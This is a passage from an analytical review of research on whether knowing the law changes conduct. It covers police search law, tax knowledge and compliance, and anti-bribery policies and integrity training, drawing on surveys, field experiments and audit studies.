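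The low scores on the exceptions may come from the wording. Two questions asked whether an officer cannot search the car "except for" a single scenario, safety in one question and evidence in the other. A chief who knew both exceptions could reasonably reject each statement as incomplete. When Totten and Cobkit instead asked which factors an officer should consider, 95% of the chiefs chose the person's ability to reach a weapon and 93% chose the likelihood of finding relevant evidence.

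The chiefs' education, training and years of service did not predict their knowledge of *Gant*, but with so few respondents, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. All but seven of those who answered the question about training said their department had offered some on vehicle searches in the previous year, and 84% of the chiefs had served for more than 25 years. An older study by Eugene Hyman, which Totten and Cobkit cite, likewise found that supervisors and senior officers knew only slightly more search law than others.

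### How often officers search unlawfully

Gould and Mastrofski (2004), in *Suspect Searches*, observed patrol officers in a medium-sized American city and compared their searches with constitutional standards. Harcourt's *Unconstitutional Police Searches and Collective Responsibility* reports that, by their conservative estimate, 30% of the 115 searches violated the Fourth Amendment. Among stop-and-frisk searches, the figure was 46%. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be about 22% to 38% if the searches were independent, but the true interval is wider because a few officers carried out most of the unlawful searches.

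Courts would have learned of almost none of these violations, since most led to no arrest, charge or citation. The usual rate of violations may be even higher, because officers may have searched more carefully with an observer present.

The department ranked in the top 20% nationally for the training hours it required of recruits. Long training did not prevent unlawful searches there, but the rate might have been higher with less training. The effect of training is also hard to estimate within one department when every recruit has to complete the same minimum.

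Most of the violations came from a few officers, whom Gould and Mastrofski describe as otherwise model officers engaged in community policing. If the whole department had misunderstood the law, the violations should have been spread more evenly. These officers may have been more willing to break the rules, and Gould and Mastrofski link the misconduct to the city's war on drugs. But the officers may also have searched more often than their colleagues, which would give them more violations even if they knew the law equally well. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare each officer's rate of unlawful searches with that officer's score on a legal test.

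The share of searches that were unlawful (30%) is close to the share of wrong answers on the four questions about forbidden conduct (36%), but the similarity is probably a coincidence. The test used a few difficult situations chosen by researchers, while patrol officers choose whom to search and may often face easier legal questions.

### Mistakes and deliberate violations

An observer can judge whether a search is lawful but can't see whether the officer believed it was. The best available way to separate ignorance from deliberate lawbreaking is to describe a search and ask officers both whether it would be lawful and whether they would carry it out. Officers who say they would carry out an unlawful search are mistaken about the law if they call the search lawful, and willing to break the law knowingly if they call it unlawful.

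*Evaluating the Fourth Amendment Exclusionary Rule* (Heffernan and Lovely, 1991) used this approach in four police departments in the north-eastern United States. Even officers with extensive training were wrong about the lawfulness of an action about a quarter of the time. In at least one scenario, officers also said they would carry out an intrusion they believed to be illegal. In Totten and Cobkit's summary of the results, about a third of the respondents made unintentional mistakes and another 15% knowingly violated the law.

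On those figures, mistakes outnumbered knowing violations by roughly two to one, but this ratio can't be applied directly to real searches. Officers have good reason not to admit to a researcher that they would break the law, so 15% may be too low. The scenarios also didn't involve a real suspect who might be carrying a gun, and an officer who would obey the rule on a questionnaire might not obey it during a real search.

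Totten and Cobkit also cite a survey, published in 1986, in which Ronald Akers and Lonn Lanza-Kaduce asked more than 200 officers in two cities about their own searches. At least once a month, 19% said they carried out searches they considered questionable, and 4% said they carried out searches they knew to be invalid. The questionable searches aren't clearly a result of either ignorance or deliberate lawbreaking. An officer who suspects that a search is unlawful could ask a supervisor or a prosecutor, but may prefer to search first.

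Both surveys suggest that officers make many unlawful searches by mistake or while unsure whether they are lawful, and some on purpose. Heffernan and Lovely argue that even if officers always tried to obey the rules, they would still commit substantial violations because they misunderstand some of them. They recommend better training and direct sanctions for officers. They also oppose a general exception to the exclusionary rule for good-faith mistakes, and regard excluding evidence as the least undesirable remedy for violations that are not egregious.

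Officers may learn search law from the exclusionary rule. In research also described by Totten and Cobkit, Myron Orfield found that Chicago narcotics officers understood why courts had excluded their evidence and searched more carefully afterwards. This fits Memory and Smith's finding that officers with more experience of court rulings scored higher. But officers can learn this way only if their searches end up in court, and most of the unlawful searches that Gould and Mastrofski observed did not.

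### What officers learn in training

Training can teach officers a rule without persuading them to follow it. Stephen Wasby's 1978 research, which Totten and Cobkit quote, found that instructors often spoke negatively about rulings that favoured defendants and seldom stressed the need to comply. A recruit in such a class might learn the rule but also learn that experienced officers resent it.

A more recent Baltimore police lesson plan, *Searches, Part 1*, instead has instructors tell officers that police have often considered only whether they are allowed to search, and that they also need to ask whether they should.

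But another part of Baltimore's training may encourage unjustified stops. Officers there and in other cities learn a list of "characteristics of an armed person" that are supposed to reveal who is carrying a handgun. In *The Pseudoscience of Gun Hunting*, Savage (2026) argues that the list has become a pseudoscientific justification for stop-and-frisk. If Savage is right, an officer who knows the legal standard of reasonable suspicion could still stop people unlawfully, failing at issue recognition because his training has taught him to see ordinary behaviour as suspicious.

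### A randomised trial of training in England

The studies so far compare officers who differ in many ways besides their legal knowledge. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, avoided this problem by running an experiment that randomly chose which officers received stop and search training. Officers in both countries generally need reasonable grounds for suspicion before they search someone for stolen goods, weapons or other prohibited items, and they must write those grounds down. The trial involved 1,323 officers from six forces who regularly used these powers. In each force, about 110 officers received the training and a similar number did not, according to the College's *Evaluation of police stop and search training*.

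The training began with some reading and a knowledge check, then a day in the classroom. It covered the law and how to apply it, unconscious bias, and how to treat people fairly during a search. Afterwards, officers took a survey about their knowledge, their attitudes and what they would do in written scenarios. The researchers also examined police records. The people who rated the written grounds for searches did not know which officers had been trained.

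In their journal article *Can police training reduce ethnic/racial disparities in stop and search?*, Miller, Alexandrou and colleagues (2020) report that training slightly improved officers' knowledge, attitudes and intentions, and that some of the gains were still present three months later. Officers also became more selective about whom they said they would search. But the records showed no clear change in how often officers searched people, how strong their grounds were, how often searches led to arrest, or the ethnic pattern of searches.

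Because allocation was random, the trial is good evidence that the course did not have a large effect on recorded searches. It is weaker evidence about legal knowledge in general, since the course improved knowledge only a little. If a small gain in knowledge produces an even smaller gain in conduct, a trial of this size could miss it. The six forces also delivered the training quite differently, and some officers may have shared what they learned with colleagues in the comparison group.

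The lack of an effect in the trial is more convincing because officers write their own search records, so training could have improved the records without improving the searches. An officer who stops a teenager on a hunch, for example, might learn to describe the boy's behaviour in more detail and leave out the hunch. Even so, the training did not improve the quality of the written grounds.

The College introduced longer training later in 2016. According to Wired-Gov's *New stop and search training and guidance for police*, constables and sergeants had to complete an online module and test followed by two days in the classroom, and sergeants took a further day on supervision. Five years later, inspectors examined 9,378 search records from England and Wales. The College of Policing's *Evaluation of AI enhanced supervision of stop and search* reports that 14% lacked sufficient grounds and another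 22% had weak ones. Inadequate grounds remained common, but without comparable figures for officers who had not taken the course, these results can't show whether the longer training helped.

### Making New York officers explain their stops

New York City changed its police officers' conduct without teaching them any new law. Officers made nearly 700,000 stops in 2011, roughly seven times as many as in 2002. They recorded each stop on a form made up mostly of check boxes. They were also supposed to write the details in their notebooks, but did not have to hand them in. On 5 March 2013, the day after lawyers suing the city asked for a similar reform, the head of patrol ordered officers to give their supervisors a written explanation of every stop at the end of each shift.

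Mummolo (2018), in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, examined about 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 in which officers suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. Before the order, they found a weapon in only about 3.5% of these stops. To estimate how much the order changed this, Mummolo used a formula of the following kind:

chance of finding a weapon = a + τ × (1 if the stop came after the order, otherwise 0) + time trend

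Here a is a baseline, the time trend allows for gradual changes on either side of 5 March, and τ is the sudden jump on the day of the order. Depending on how Mummolo modelled the trend, the jump was between 1 and 5 percentage points, which would raise the rate from 3.5% to between 4.5% and 8.5%. Crime in the city and the composition of the police force are unlikely to have changed so sharply on the same day.

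The rate rose because officers made fewer fruitless stops. Some estimates show a fall of about 120 weapon stops a day, with no detectable change in the number that found a weapon. Suppose officers make 300 stops a day and find 10 weapons, a rate of 3.3%. If they make 100 fewer fruitless stops, they still find 10 weapons and the rate rises to 5%. Making fewer stops was not enough by itself, because stops had also fallen sharply in 2012 and the rate stayed much the same.

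Several of the six officers whom Mummolo interviewed said the order made them feel that supervisors were watching and might punish them for bad stops. The timing fits this explanation, since officers can't have learned much search law overnight. They must already have been able to tell stronger grounds from weaker ones. Many of the weak stops before the order were therefore probably not caused by ignorance. But an officer may know that a stop is unlikely to find a weapon without knowing that it is unlawful.

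The share of stops that find weapons is only a rough guide to legality, because a lawful stop can find nothing and an unlawful stop can find a gun. There was no evidence that the order removed racial disparities in that share. Princeton University's *Police officers highly motivated by supervisor scrutiny* (2017) adds that the data come from one city and that it is difficult to tell how long the effect lasted.

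Officers might also have kept making fruitless stops without recording them, which would raise the rate even if their conduct had not changed. Mummolo considers reporting bias very unlikely to explain the result. For example, officers do not seem to have relabelled failed weapon stops as stops for other crimes, because the total number of recorded stops across all categories fell. That check cannot detect stops that officers never recorded.

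### Why writing reasons down may not be enough

The New York order appears to have changed conduct more than the English training did, but the two studies are not fully comparable. The English researchers assigned training at random and measured arrests and the grounds officers recorded, while Mummolo compared one city before and after an order and measured weapons found. New York police were also making an unusually large number of stops, so they had many weak ones they could drop. A fairer comparison would randomly assign some officers in the same force to training and others to closer supervision.

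English officers already had to write down their grounds for a search, and their sergeants were supposed to check those grounds. The inspectors' findings suggest that these requirements achieve little if sergeants don't know what reasonable grounds look like or don't examine them carefully. New York officers had also long been supposed to keep notes on their stops, and the change in 2013 was that supervisors would see those notes.

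Six British forces have since tried to make this supervision easier. Between October 2025 and January 2026, some of their sergeants could use an AI agent that compared an officer's written grounds for a search with the legal code of practice and drafted feedback for the officer. The College of Policing designed the evaluation to compare areas where sergeants had the tool with areas where they did not. It measures whether fewer searches have weak grounds, but officers could achieve that just by learning to write what the tool accepts, so it also measures whether more searches lead to a criminal justice outcome, which better wording alone would not change.

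## Tax knowledge and paying tax

Taxpayers can save money by knowing tax law, whereas police officers rarely profit from knowing search law. Taxpayers also need to know some tax law to comply at all, because a plumber can't work out from a sense of fairness how much of her phone bill counts as a business expense or when her return is due. Knowledge could therefore lead people to pay more of the tax they owe or less of it, and researchers have found examples of both.

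### Error, avoidance and evasion

An honest error on a tax return is a mistake about the rules or the figures. Avoidance means using the law to owe less, for example by paying into a pension that reduces taxable income. Evasion means deliberately breaking the law to pay less, usually by hiding income. Avoidance and evasion both cost the state money, but *Everyday representations of tax avoidance, tax evasion, and tax flight* (Kirchler, Maciejovsky and Schneider, 2003) found that respondents judged avoidance more favourably than evasion.

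Suppose a self-employed photographer owes 30% tax on her profits. Companies pay her €35,000 a year by bank transfer, and couples pay her €15,000 in cash for weddings. Her business costs are €8,000, so her true profit is €42,000. She also deducts €3,000 for ordinary clothes, wrongly believing that the law allows it. She reports a profit of €39,000 and pays €11,700, which is €900 too little.

A self-employed woman takes a course in tax law one winter. She learns that she can deduct pension contributions but not clothes, and that companies report what they pay her to the tax office, while the couples who hire her don't. Her income and costs are the same the next year, but she fills in her tax return differently.

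| What she does after the course | Type of change | Effect on tax paid |
|---|---|---|
| Stops deducting clothes | Corrects an error | +€900 |
| Pays €5,000 into a pension | Avoidance | −€1,500 |
| Leaves out €10,000 of wedding cash | Evasion | −€3,000 |

She now pays €8,100. A researcher who counted mistaken deductions would conclude that the course had improved her compliance, while one who traced the cash would conclude that it had worsened it. A researcher who looked only at her total tax would see that it fell by €3,600, but not that she was entitled to save €1,500 of that.

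Errors can also cost the taxpayer money. Mascagni, Santoro and Mukama (2019), in *Teach to Comply?*, point out that uninformed taxpayers may fail to comply because the system confuses them, but may also miss tax benefits they could claim. Someone who learns about such a benefit will pay less tax without breaking any law.

Auditors can usually establish that a return is wrong more easily than they can establish why. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) projects in *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) that people and companies failed to pay $696 billion, or 15%, of the tax they owed for 2022 voluntarily and on time. This gross tax gap combines mistakes, fraud and late payment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimates in *Tax Fraud* (2026) that deliberate fraud costs between $116 billion and $304 billion a year.

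If all of that fraud fell within the tax gap, it would make up between 17% and 44% of the gap. The share is probably lower, because the fraud estimate also covers business that people hide entirely from the government, which the IRS can measure only in part. So more than half of the gap probably isn't fraud. The rest includes much of the $94 billion in tax that people reported correctly but didn't pay on time, so it isn't all honest error.

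### Why surveys are weak evidence

Surveys have linked tax knowledge to compliance in several countries. The ICTD, a research centre on taxation in lower-income countries, cites survey evidence from Eswatini that tax knowledge and compliance are highly correlated. *We Learn Not for School but for Life* uses a specially designed index of tax literacy and suggests that governments could improve compliance by raising tax literacy.

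These surveys typically ask people whether they pay the tax they owe, whether evasion is acceptable, or what they would do in a hypothetical situation. They can't measure evasion directly, and they have the usual weaknesses of self-reports. People may also sincerely disapprove of evasion and do it anyway.

Another problem is that knowledge and compliance scores often come from the same questionnaire. Some people like to present themselves as responsible citizens, and will claim both to understand their taxes and to pay them. Let K be a person's real knowledge, C their real compliance, and S their tendency to give answers that make them look good. The questionnaire then measures:

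knowledge score = K + S

compliance score = C + S

Suppose that tax knowledge, tax compliance and the desire to look responsible are unrelated to one another. If that desire accounts for 25% of the variation in people's scores for both knowledge and compliance, the two scores will still have a correlation of 0.25. This problem is worst when people rate their own knowledge. A test with right and wrong answers largely avoids it, because wanting to look responsible doesn't help anyone calculate a deduction.

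A meta-analysis such as *Factors informing tax compliance* (Reddy, Moodley and Olugbara, 2024) pools the results of earlier studies. Pooling reduces random error, but if every questionnaire inflates the correlation between tax knowledge and compliance in the same way, the average will be inflated too.

Hofmann, Voracek and colleagues (2017), in *Tax compliance across sociodemographic categories*, pooled research on age, sex, education and income, and found almost no overall link between education and tax compliance. This doesn't rule out an effect of tax knowledge, because people can be well educated without knowing how to complete a tax return.

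A real correlation between tax knowledge and compliance could also arise because people learn the rules by following them, for example over twenty years of filing returns.

### Students who take tax courses

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by measuring the same people before and after they learn tax law. Eriksen and Fallan (1996), in *Tax knowledge and attitudes towards taxation*, did this with Norwegian students. One group took a course in tax law and the other a course in marketing, and both answered questions about taxation at the beginning and end. The students who studied tax law came to see the tax system as fairer and took a stricter view of evading tax themselves.

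The comparison with marketing students makes this design better than a single survey. But the students were not randomly assigned to courses, and those who choose tax law may be more willing to change their minds about tax. After a term of tax law, they could probably also guess which answers their teacher would like. More importantly, the study measured attitudes rather than tax compliance, and few students have much income to underreport.

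The effect on attitudes may not be general. *The Impact of Tax Knowledge on the Perceptions of Tax Fairness* followed students on an introductory tax course in New Zealand and found that greater knowledge had no significant effect on how fair they thought the system was or on their attitudes towards compliance. Course content may matter, since students may come to respect the system more if they learn what taxes pay for and why the rates are what they are than if they spend the term on exemptions for property investors.

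Accountants who prepare other people's tax returns must follow their profession's standards. In a California study, *Accounting Students' Likelihood of Compliance with Tax Preparation Standards*, Monsour, Elias and Cruz described six situations covered by these standards to 224 accounting students. In five of the six, a significant portion of the students said they were unlikely to follow the standard. Students who had studied the standards in class were no more likely to say they would follow them than those who had not.

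Many students admitted they would not comply, even though they might be expected to exaggerate how well they would behave. The lack of difference between the groups suggests that ignorance was not the main reason for this. These answers are only evidence about intentions, and some of the students may change their minds when a real licence is at stake.

McGraw and Scholz, in *Appeals to Civic Virtue versus Attention to Self-Interest*, obtained data from tax returns rather than relying on intentions alone. They showed American taxpayers one of two videotapes before the taxpayers filed their returns for 1987, the first year affected by a major tax reform. One tape covered the reform's consequences for society and the duty to obey the law, while the other covered its consequences for the viewer and ways to reduce a tax bill. A control group got no information about the reform.

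Neither tape had a clear effect on compliance. This gives little support to the idea that a lecture on civic duty improves compliance, but it is also some evidence that teaching people to reduce their tax doesn't automatically lead them to cheat. However, one videotape is very little exposure to either message, and the photographer's course would have taught her far more.

### Training new taxpayers in Rwanda

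Tax knowledge should matter most to people who have very little of it. In Rwanda, the tax authority trains people who have recently registered a business. Many new businesses don't file a tax return at all. According to the ICTD, about 46% of new taxpayers submit a declaration.

Mascagni and colleagues combined surveys with the tax authority's records to examine both what taxpayers knew and whether they filed. Knowledge was very low at first and rose substantially after training. According to the ICTD, attending also increased the probability of filing by about 30%, which would raise the filing rate from a base of 46% to about 60%. The later journal version, Mascagni and colleagues (2025), reports large improvements for new taxpayers on three measures of compliance, including filing.

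Filing records are better evidence than surveys of attitudes because they show what taxpayers did, regardless of how they want to appear. The main difficulty is that business owners who attend a tax class may already be more willing to comply than those who don't, so the estimate of the class's effect is only as reliable as the researchers' correction for that difference. A class may also influence filing in ways other than teaching the rules. For example, an owner who meets a tax official there and learns that she is on the official's list may file because she thinks the authority would notice if she didn't.

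Filing is also the kind of compliance that depends most on knowledge. An honest shopkeeper will fail to file if she doesn't know that she must or how to complete the form. A shopkeeper who knows both can still file on time and leave out half her sales. The training could therefore have corrected many unintentional errors and omissions without reducing evasion much.

The benefits may last, because businesses that fail to file in their first year are very unlikely to file later. They may not be as large elsewhere. A German electrician who has filed for years already knows about tax returns, so a class could correct only smaller mistakes. Britain includes tax in the financial education that state-maintained secondary schools must provide, but *Further Improving our Understanding of the Tax Awareness, Tax Literacy* notes that researchers know little about how this teaching affects behaviour in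 the long term.

### Simpler letters in Belgium

Governments can also reduce how much people need to know. *How to Improve Tax Compliance?* (De Neve, Imbert and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which Belgium's tax administration varied the letters it sent to income taxpayers at different stages of the tax process. The experiments covered all income taxpayers, a sample of 6,689,779 people according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Different Messaging Strategies on Tax Compliance in Belgium*.

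The tax administration sent some taxpayers its usual letter and others a simplified one. Other versions added a warning about the consequences of not complying, or an appeal to tax morale, meaning people's sense that they ought to pay. Simplifying the letter substantially increased compliance. Warnings increased it further, as deterrence theory would predict. Appeals to tax morale did not increase compliance and often reduced it.

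These results are much more reliable than those of the surveys because they come from a large sample and real filing and payment records. They are good evidence that some people fail to comply because they find it hard to work out what to do. But a simplified letter only tells people what they must do when they need to do it, and most of them would probably score no higher on a tax test a month later. The letter also saves effort, so it could help people who already knew the rule but kept putting off an unpleasant task. If a company shortens its internal policies and compliance improves, the same two explanations apply.

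The letters also dealt mainly with filing and with paying sums the administration already knew about. If a Belgian photographer leaves cash she earned at weddings off her return, her tax bill will be too low. If a clear letter then persuades her to pay that bill on time, she will count as compliant even though she underreported her income.

Reminders have also increased compliance slightly elsewhere. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) pooled experiments that sent messages to taxpayers, about a quarter of whom complied without any message. Simple reminders increased compliance by 2.7 percentage points, and messages about tax morale added another 1.4 points. The second figure conflicts with the Belgian results, so the effect of moral appeals probably depends on their wording or on the country. Most people who respond to a reminder presumably knew they owed the tax and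 had forgotten or delayed.

### Using tax knowledge to get a larger refund

Better information helped people in Rwanda and Belgium comply with the law, but evidence from the earned income tax credit in the United States suggests that tax knowledge can also help people break it. The credit pays money to low-income workers, mostly parents. It rises with earnings up to a limit, stays level over a range of earnings, and then shrinks as earnings rise further. Someone who knows how the credit works knows which income produces the largest refund.

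Self-employed people can choose what income to report more easily than employees, whose employers also report it. Suppose a self-employed cleaner with two children earned $8,000 in a year when the earned income tax credit was 40% of earnings up to about $12,600. If she reported $12,000, her credit would increase by 40% of the extra $4,000, or $1,600. She would also owe self-employment tax of about 14% on the extra $4,000, or about $565, so she would gain about $1,035. A cleaner who earned $20,000 could instead gain by reporting less.

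Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013), in *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods*, used the share of people in each Zip code who reported self-employment income at the level that maximised their refund as a measure of how well local people understood the Earned Income Tax Credit. This share varied a great deal between areas. Because the study didn't test anyone's knowledge directly, the measure could partly reflect dishonesty, or a local tax preparer who is willing to invent income for clients.

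Two other findings suggest that knowledge was involved. People who moved to an area where this kind of reporting was common started to do it themselves, but those who moved away did not stop. People keep their knowledge when they move, but if they had merely been copying their neighbours' standards of honesty, those who moved away should have stopped.

The researchers also examined parents who became eligible for a larger credit when they had a child. After the birth, employees in high-knowledge neighbourhoods changed their earnings more than those in low-knowledge neighbourhoods. Chetty and colleagues estimate that, in the range where the credit rises with earnings, a 1% increase in the reward for working raises earnings by 0.21% nationally and by 0.58% in high-knowledge neighbourhoods. Employers report wages to the IRS, so these workers must really have earned more.

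People who understood the credit responded to it differently depending on how they earned their money. Employees worked more, which is lawful and what the credit is meant to encourage. Many self-employed people could simply report an income that gave them a larger credit.

Teaching people about the credit may not have the same effect. *Teaching the Tax Code* (Chetty and Saez, 2013) reports a randomised experiment with 43,000 clients of the tax preparation company H&R Block, in which preparers explained the credit to half of the clients. The study found no significant effect on earnings the following year in the sample as a whole, although the results seemed to depend on which preparer gave the explanation. One brief explanation may be too little to change people's working hours, whereas residents of high-knowledge areas may have heard about the credit many times from people they trust.

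### Chinese lawyers who take cash

*Tax Evasion and Risk Perceptions among Lawyers in China* (Oei, 2016) describes how some lawyers evade tax by taking on clients privately. The lawyer doesn't tell their firm about the case, accepts cash and gives the client no tax receipt. This hides the income from the tax authority and lets the lawyer keep the firm's share of the fee.

Oei summarises van Rooij's *Weak Enforcement, Strong Deterrence* (2016), which comes from a half-year study with about 100 interviews. Van Rooij and Wang explain in *Lawyers and Tax Payment* that the interviews were with lawyers, tax officials, justice authorities and academics. The lawyers knew that they had to declare their fees, and they knew which features of a payment would leave a record. A company would probably want a receipt for its accounts, while a private client with a divorce case might not.

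The lawyers knew less about the risks. They had only a vague idea of the penalties and judged the chance of being caught case by case. The tax authority rarely enforced the rules, yet most of the lawyers considered evasion risky. Van Rooij found that they feared clients most directly, and the firm and the state more distantly. A client who has paid in cash knows about the evasion and could report the lawyer after losing the case.

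These interviews are good evidence that legal training doesn't prevent tax evasion. They don't show that it causes evasion, because the study had no comparison group of other Chinese professionals, such as dentists or architects. This method also doesn't require much legal skill, since plumbers who offer a discount for cash understand it too. The lawyers' accounts suggest that people decide whether to evade partly by considering who else knows about the money.

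### Income that someone else reports

Audits in the United States and Denmark support that explanation. American employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax, which means they deduct it before paying the worker. Banks report interest, and pension funds report pensions, usually without withholding. No third party reports most of what a sole trader, landlord or farmer earns. The IRS gives the following figures for individual income tax.

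| Who reports the income | Examples | Share of income misreported | Tax lost for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer, who also withholds tax | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| The payer, usually without withholding | Interest, dividends, pensions | 6% | $22 billion |
| Almost nobody except the taxpayer | Sole traders' profits, rents, farm income | 55% | $179 billion |

These were still the latest official figures in November 2026, because the IRS had not published the update due in autumn 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. The misreporting rates are much older than the dollar amounts. They come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the projections for 2022 assume taxpayers have behaved the same way since. The IRS also adjusts the audit results upwards to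 allow for income its examiners missed, so the 55% is partly a statistical estimate.

The rates are net, which helps to separate error from evasion. The calculation is:

net misreporting = (income understated − income overstated) / income that people should have reported

The denominator ignores minus signs, so a loss counts as a positive amount. If three shopkeepers each made $50,000 but reported $20,000, $50,000 and $55,000, the understatement would be $30,000 and the overstatement $5,000, giving a net rate of $25,000 / $150,000, or about 17%. If people made honest mistakes equally often in both directions, the mistakes would cancel out and the net rate would be close to zero. A net rate of 55% means that sole traders, landlords and farmers mostly err in their own favour. That suggests a good deal of evasion, although some honest mistakes also lower reported income, because people are more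 likely to forget a payment they received than to report one they didn't.

Differences in tax knowledge are unlikely to explain a gap between 1% and 55%. A sole trader generally has to know more tax law than an employee, so if knowledge were the main influence, sole traders should comply at least as well. But the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of opportunity, because reporting by employers prevents both evasion and honest error. Employees only have to copy the right number from a form, while sole traders have to keep records all year and decide which costs to deduct. People who become self-employed may also differ from those who don't.

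Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) examined this experimentally in Denmark in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*. The tax authorities thoroughly audited a random half of a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual taxpayers and did not audit the other half. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both groups.

The audits found almost no evasion of income that employers, banks and others had reported. Kleven and colleagues' working paper gives a rate of 0.3%, compared with 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate was roughly:

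0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% = 2.1%

Danes paid nearly all the tax they owed, but they failed to report more than a third of the income they could easily have hidden. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) attributes low tax evasion in rich countries more to third-party reporting than to moral reluctance to cheat. Danish taxpayers would look very honest to a researcher who saw only the overall figure and didn't know where their income came from.

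The letters separate the effect of opportunity from that of knowledge better than the audit rates do, because they contained no information about tax law. Recipients declared more self-reported income than people who didn't get a letter, while income reported by third parties didn't change. Some recipients may have checked their records more carefully and found honest mistakes, but many must have known, or at least suspected, that their usual return would leave something out.

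People who had been audited also reported more income the following year, but here knowledge and perceived risk are harder to separate. An audited shopkeeper may learn that a certain payment is taxable, and she also learns that the authorities do check. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing taxpayers' knowledge before a random audit and then comparing high and low scorers separately on each type of income. If knowledge mainly prevents mistakes, high scorers should make fewer of them, including mistakes that make them overpay. If it mainly helps people evade tax, high scorers should understate more of the income that nobody else reports to the authorities.

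## Anti-bribery rules in a company and integrity training for law students

Most taxpayers have to find out the rules for themselves, but large companies give their employees written rules and often train them. They expect employees to learn the rules and then follow them. An experiment in a technology company tested whether employees did both, and the results were disappointing.

### Three versions of a policy

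In *Is Less More?*, Koebis, Oded and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,235 employees of a company to four groups. According to Radical Compliance's *Study*, the company was headquartered in Europe and was about to introduce its first anti-corruption policy in autumn 2021. One group received a traditional 19-page policy in legal language, another a two-page version, and a third a single illustrated page of essential rules, while the control group received no policy.

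Employees could study the policy for as long as they liked. They then took a multiple-choice test on it, answered questions about social norms, and played a bribery game with real rewards. In one test question, they had to pick the situation that did not raise a red flag under the policy.

None of the three versions improved test scores or reduced corrupt behaviour compared with no policy, and no version did better than another. Forgetting can't explain the test scores, because employees took the test straight after reading. The sample of about 309 people per group was large enough to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations between the control group and everyone who received a policy. If scores had a standard deviation of 15 marks out of 100, that difference would be about three marks.

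Some employees may have skimmed the policy. Others may have been able to answer the test questions without it, since anyone can guess that a cash payment to an official's cousin looks suspicious. In that case, employees who read the policy could still have learned something the test didn't cover, such as the exact limit on the value of gifts they may accept.

The experiment can't show that greater knowledge fails to change conduct, because it didn't produce greater knowledge. If a policy affects conduct only by teaching people the rules, researchers can estimate the effect of knowledge as follows:

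effect of knowledge on conduct = effect of policy on conduct / effect of policy on test scores

For example, if reading the policy raised scores by 10 marks and cut bribery by 5 percentage points, each extra mark would reduce bribery by half a percentage point. In the technology company, both effects were close to zero, so dividing one by the other gives no meaningful estimate. The trial of stop and search training in England had a milder version of this problem because it raised officers' knowledge only slightly.

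The experiment shows that employees may not learn rules just because a company issues them. A record that every employee opened the policy does not prove that they learned anything from it. But the experiment covered only one company, where employees read a document on their own. Radical Compliance suggests interactive policies that let employees ask about their own situations, which the experiment did not test.

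### How norms can link test scores to conduct

Employees' beliefs about social norms predicted their test answers and their behaviour better than the policies did. Wright notes in *Does the length of codes of conduct matter?* that employees who thought others would accept unethical behaviour did worse on the knowledge test. Those who thought bribery was normal were also more likely to bribe in the game. Employees seem to have answered partly based on what they thought was normal, much as people often assume that the law matches their own norms.

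Perceived norms could therefore make knowledge and conduct look linked even if neither affects the other. If norms are the only connection between them, and all the relations are linear, then:

correlation of test scores with honest conduct = (correlation of norms with test scores) × (correlation of norms with honest conduct)

Suppose, for illustration, that the two correlations on the right are 0.4 and 0.5. The correlation between test scores and honest conduct is then 0.2. If a compliance department uses the test to identify offices where bribery is more likely, it would do better to find out why employees there think bribery is normal than to teach them the test answers.

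The company experiment did not vary norms at random, so it can't establish that they caused the behaviour. An employee who is willing to pay a bribe may justify it by saying that everyone does it. Someone who dislikes bribery may assume that most colleagues do too.

Researchers in South Africa came closer to testing the effect of norms by putting up posters around a medium-sized town about changing behaviour. *Social norms of corruption in the field* (2022) reports on 311 people who took part before, during or after the campaign. The posters seemed to make people think bribery was less common and to reduce bribery in a game. This evidence is useful, but the study compared results over time, so other events in the town could have affected them.

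Anti-corruption messages can also backfire. *The Curse of Good Intentions* reports a field experiment that tested five messages on a representative sample of households in Lagos, Nigeria. Most failed to discourage people from paying a bribe in a game, and some made people more willing to pay. A warning about corruption may remind people how common it is, and someone who thinks everyone else pays may see little point in refusing.

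### Training Ukrainian law students

*Anti-corruption and compliance policies* (Grabher-Meyer, 2025) describes an experiment in Ukraine that varied both integrity training and what people knew about their peers. The research team recruited 496 law students and randomly offered the training to 242 of them. The training consisted of six two-hour online sessions over two weeks in May 2021, including workshops, case studies and talks by lawyers known for their integrity. The students gave it an average rating of 4.77 out of 5.

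In July, 252 of the students played an online bribery game, each as an intermediary between a firm that wanted a public contract and an official who would accept a bribe. The firm, the intermediary, the official and a member of society each started with 70 hryvnias (about $2.55). The contract was worth 50 hryvnias to the firm, which had a 5% chance of winning it without a bribe. The intermediary knew the smallest bribe the official would accept and could say nothing, tell the firm the true amount, or exaggerate it and keep the difference.

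Suppose the official wants 10 hryvnias, the student asks the firm for 25, and the firm pays. The firm ends up with 95 hryvnias, the student with 85, the official with 80 and the member of society with 35. If the student keeps quiet, everyone keeps the 70 they started with, and the firm still has its small chance of winning the contract.

Before the game, the researchers told a randomly chosen half of the students that 75% of the intermediaries in their group had received training in integrity, ethics and anti-corruption. Among students who received neither the training nor this message, 55% helped to arrange a bribe. The table shows how each of the other groups differed from this comparison group, in percentage points.

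| Group | All students | First-year students | Older students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered training only | +1 | −15 | +12 |
| Told about their peers only | −4 | −25 | +10 |
| Both | 0 | −21 | +17 |

Training alone therefore made almost no difference overall, and the message made almost none either. But the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for training alone runs from about 17 points less bribery to 19 points more. In an earlier study of Indian business students, ethics training raised the share who behaved ethically from 20% to about 39%. This experiment is reasonable evidence against an effect that large, but it can't rule out a 10-point reduction in bribery.

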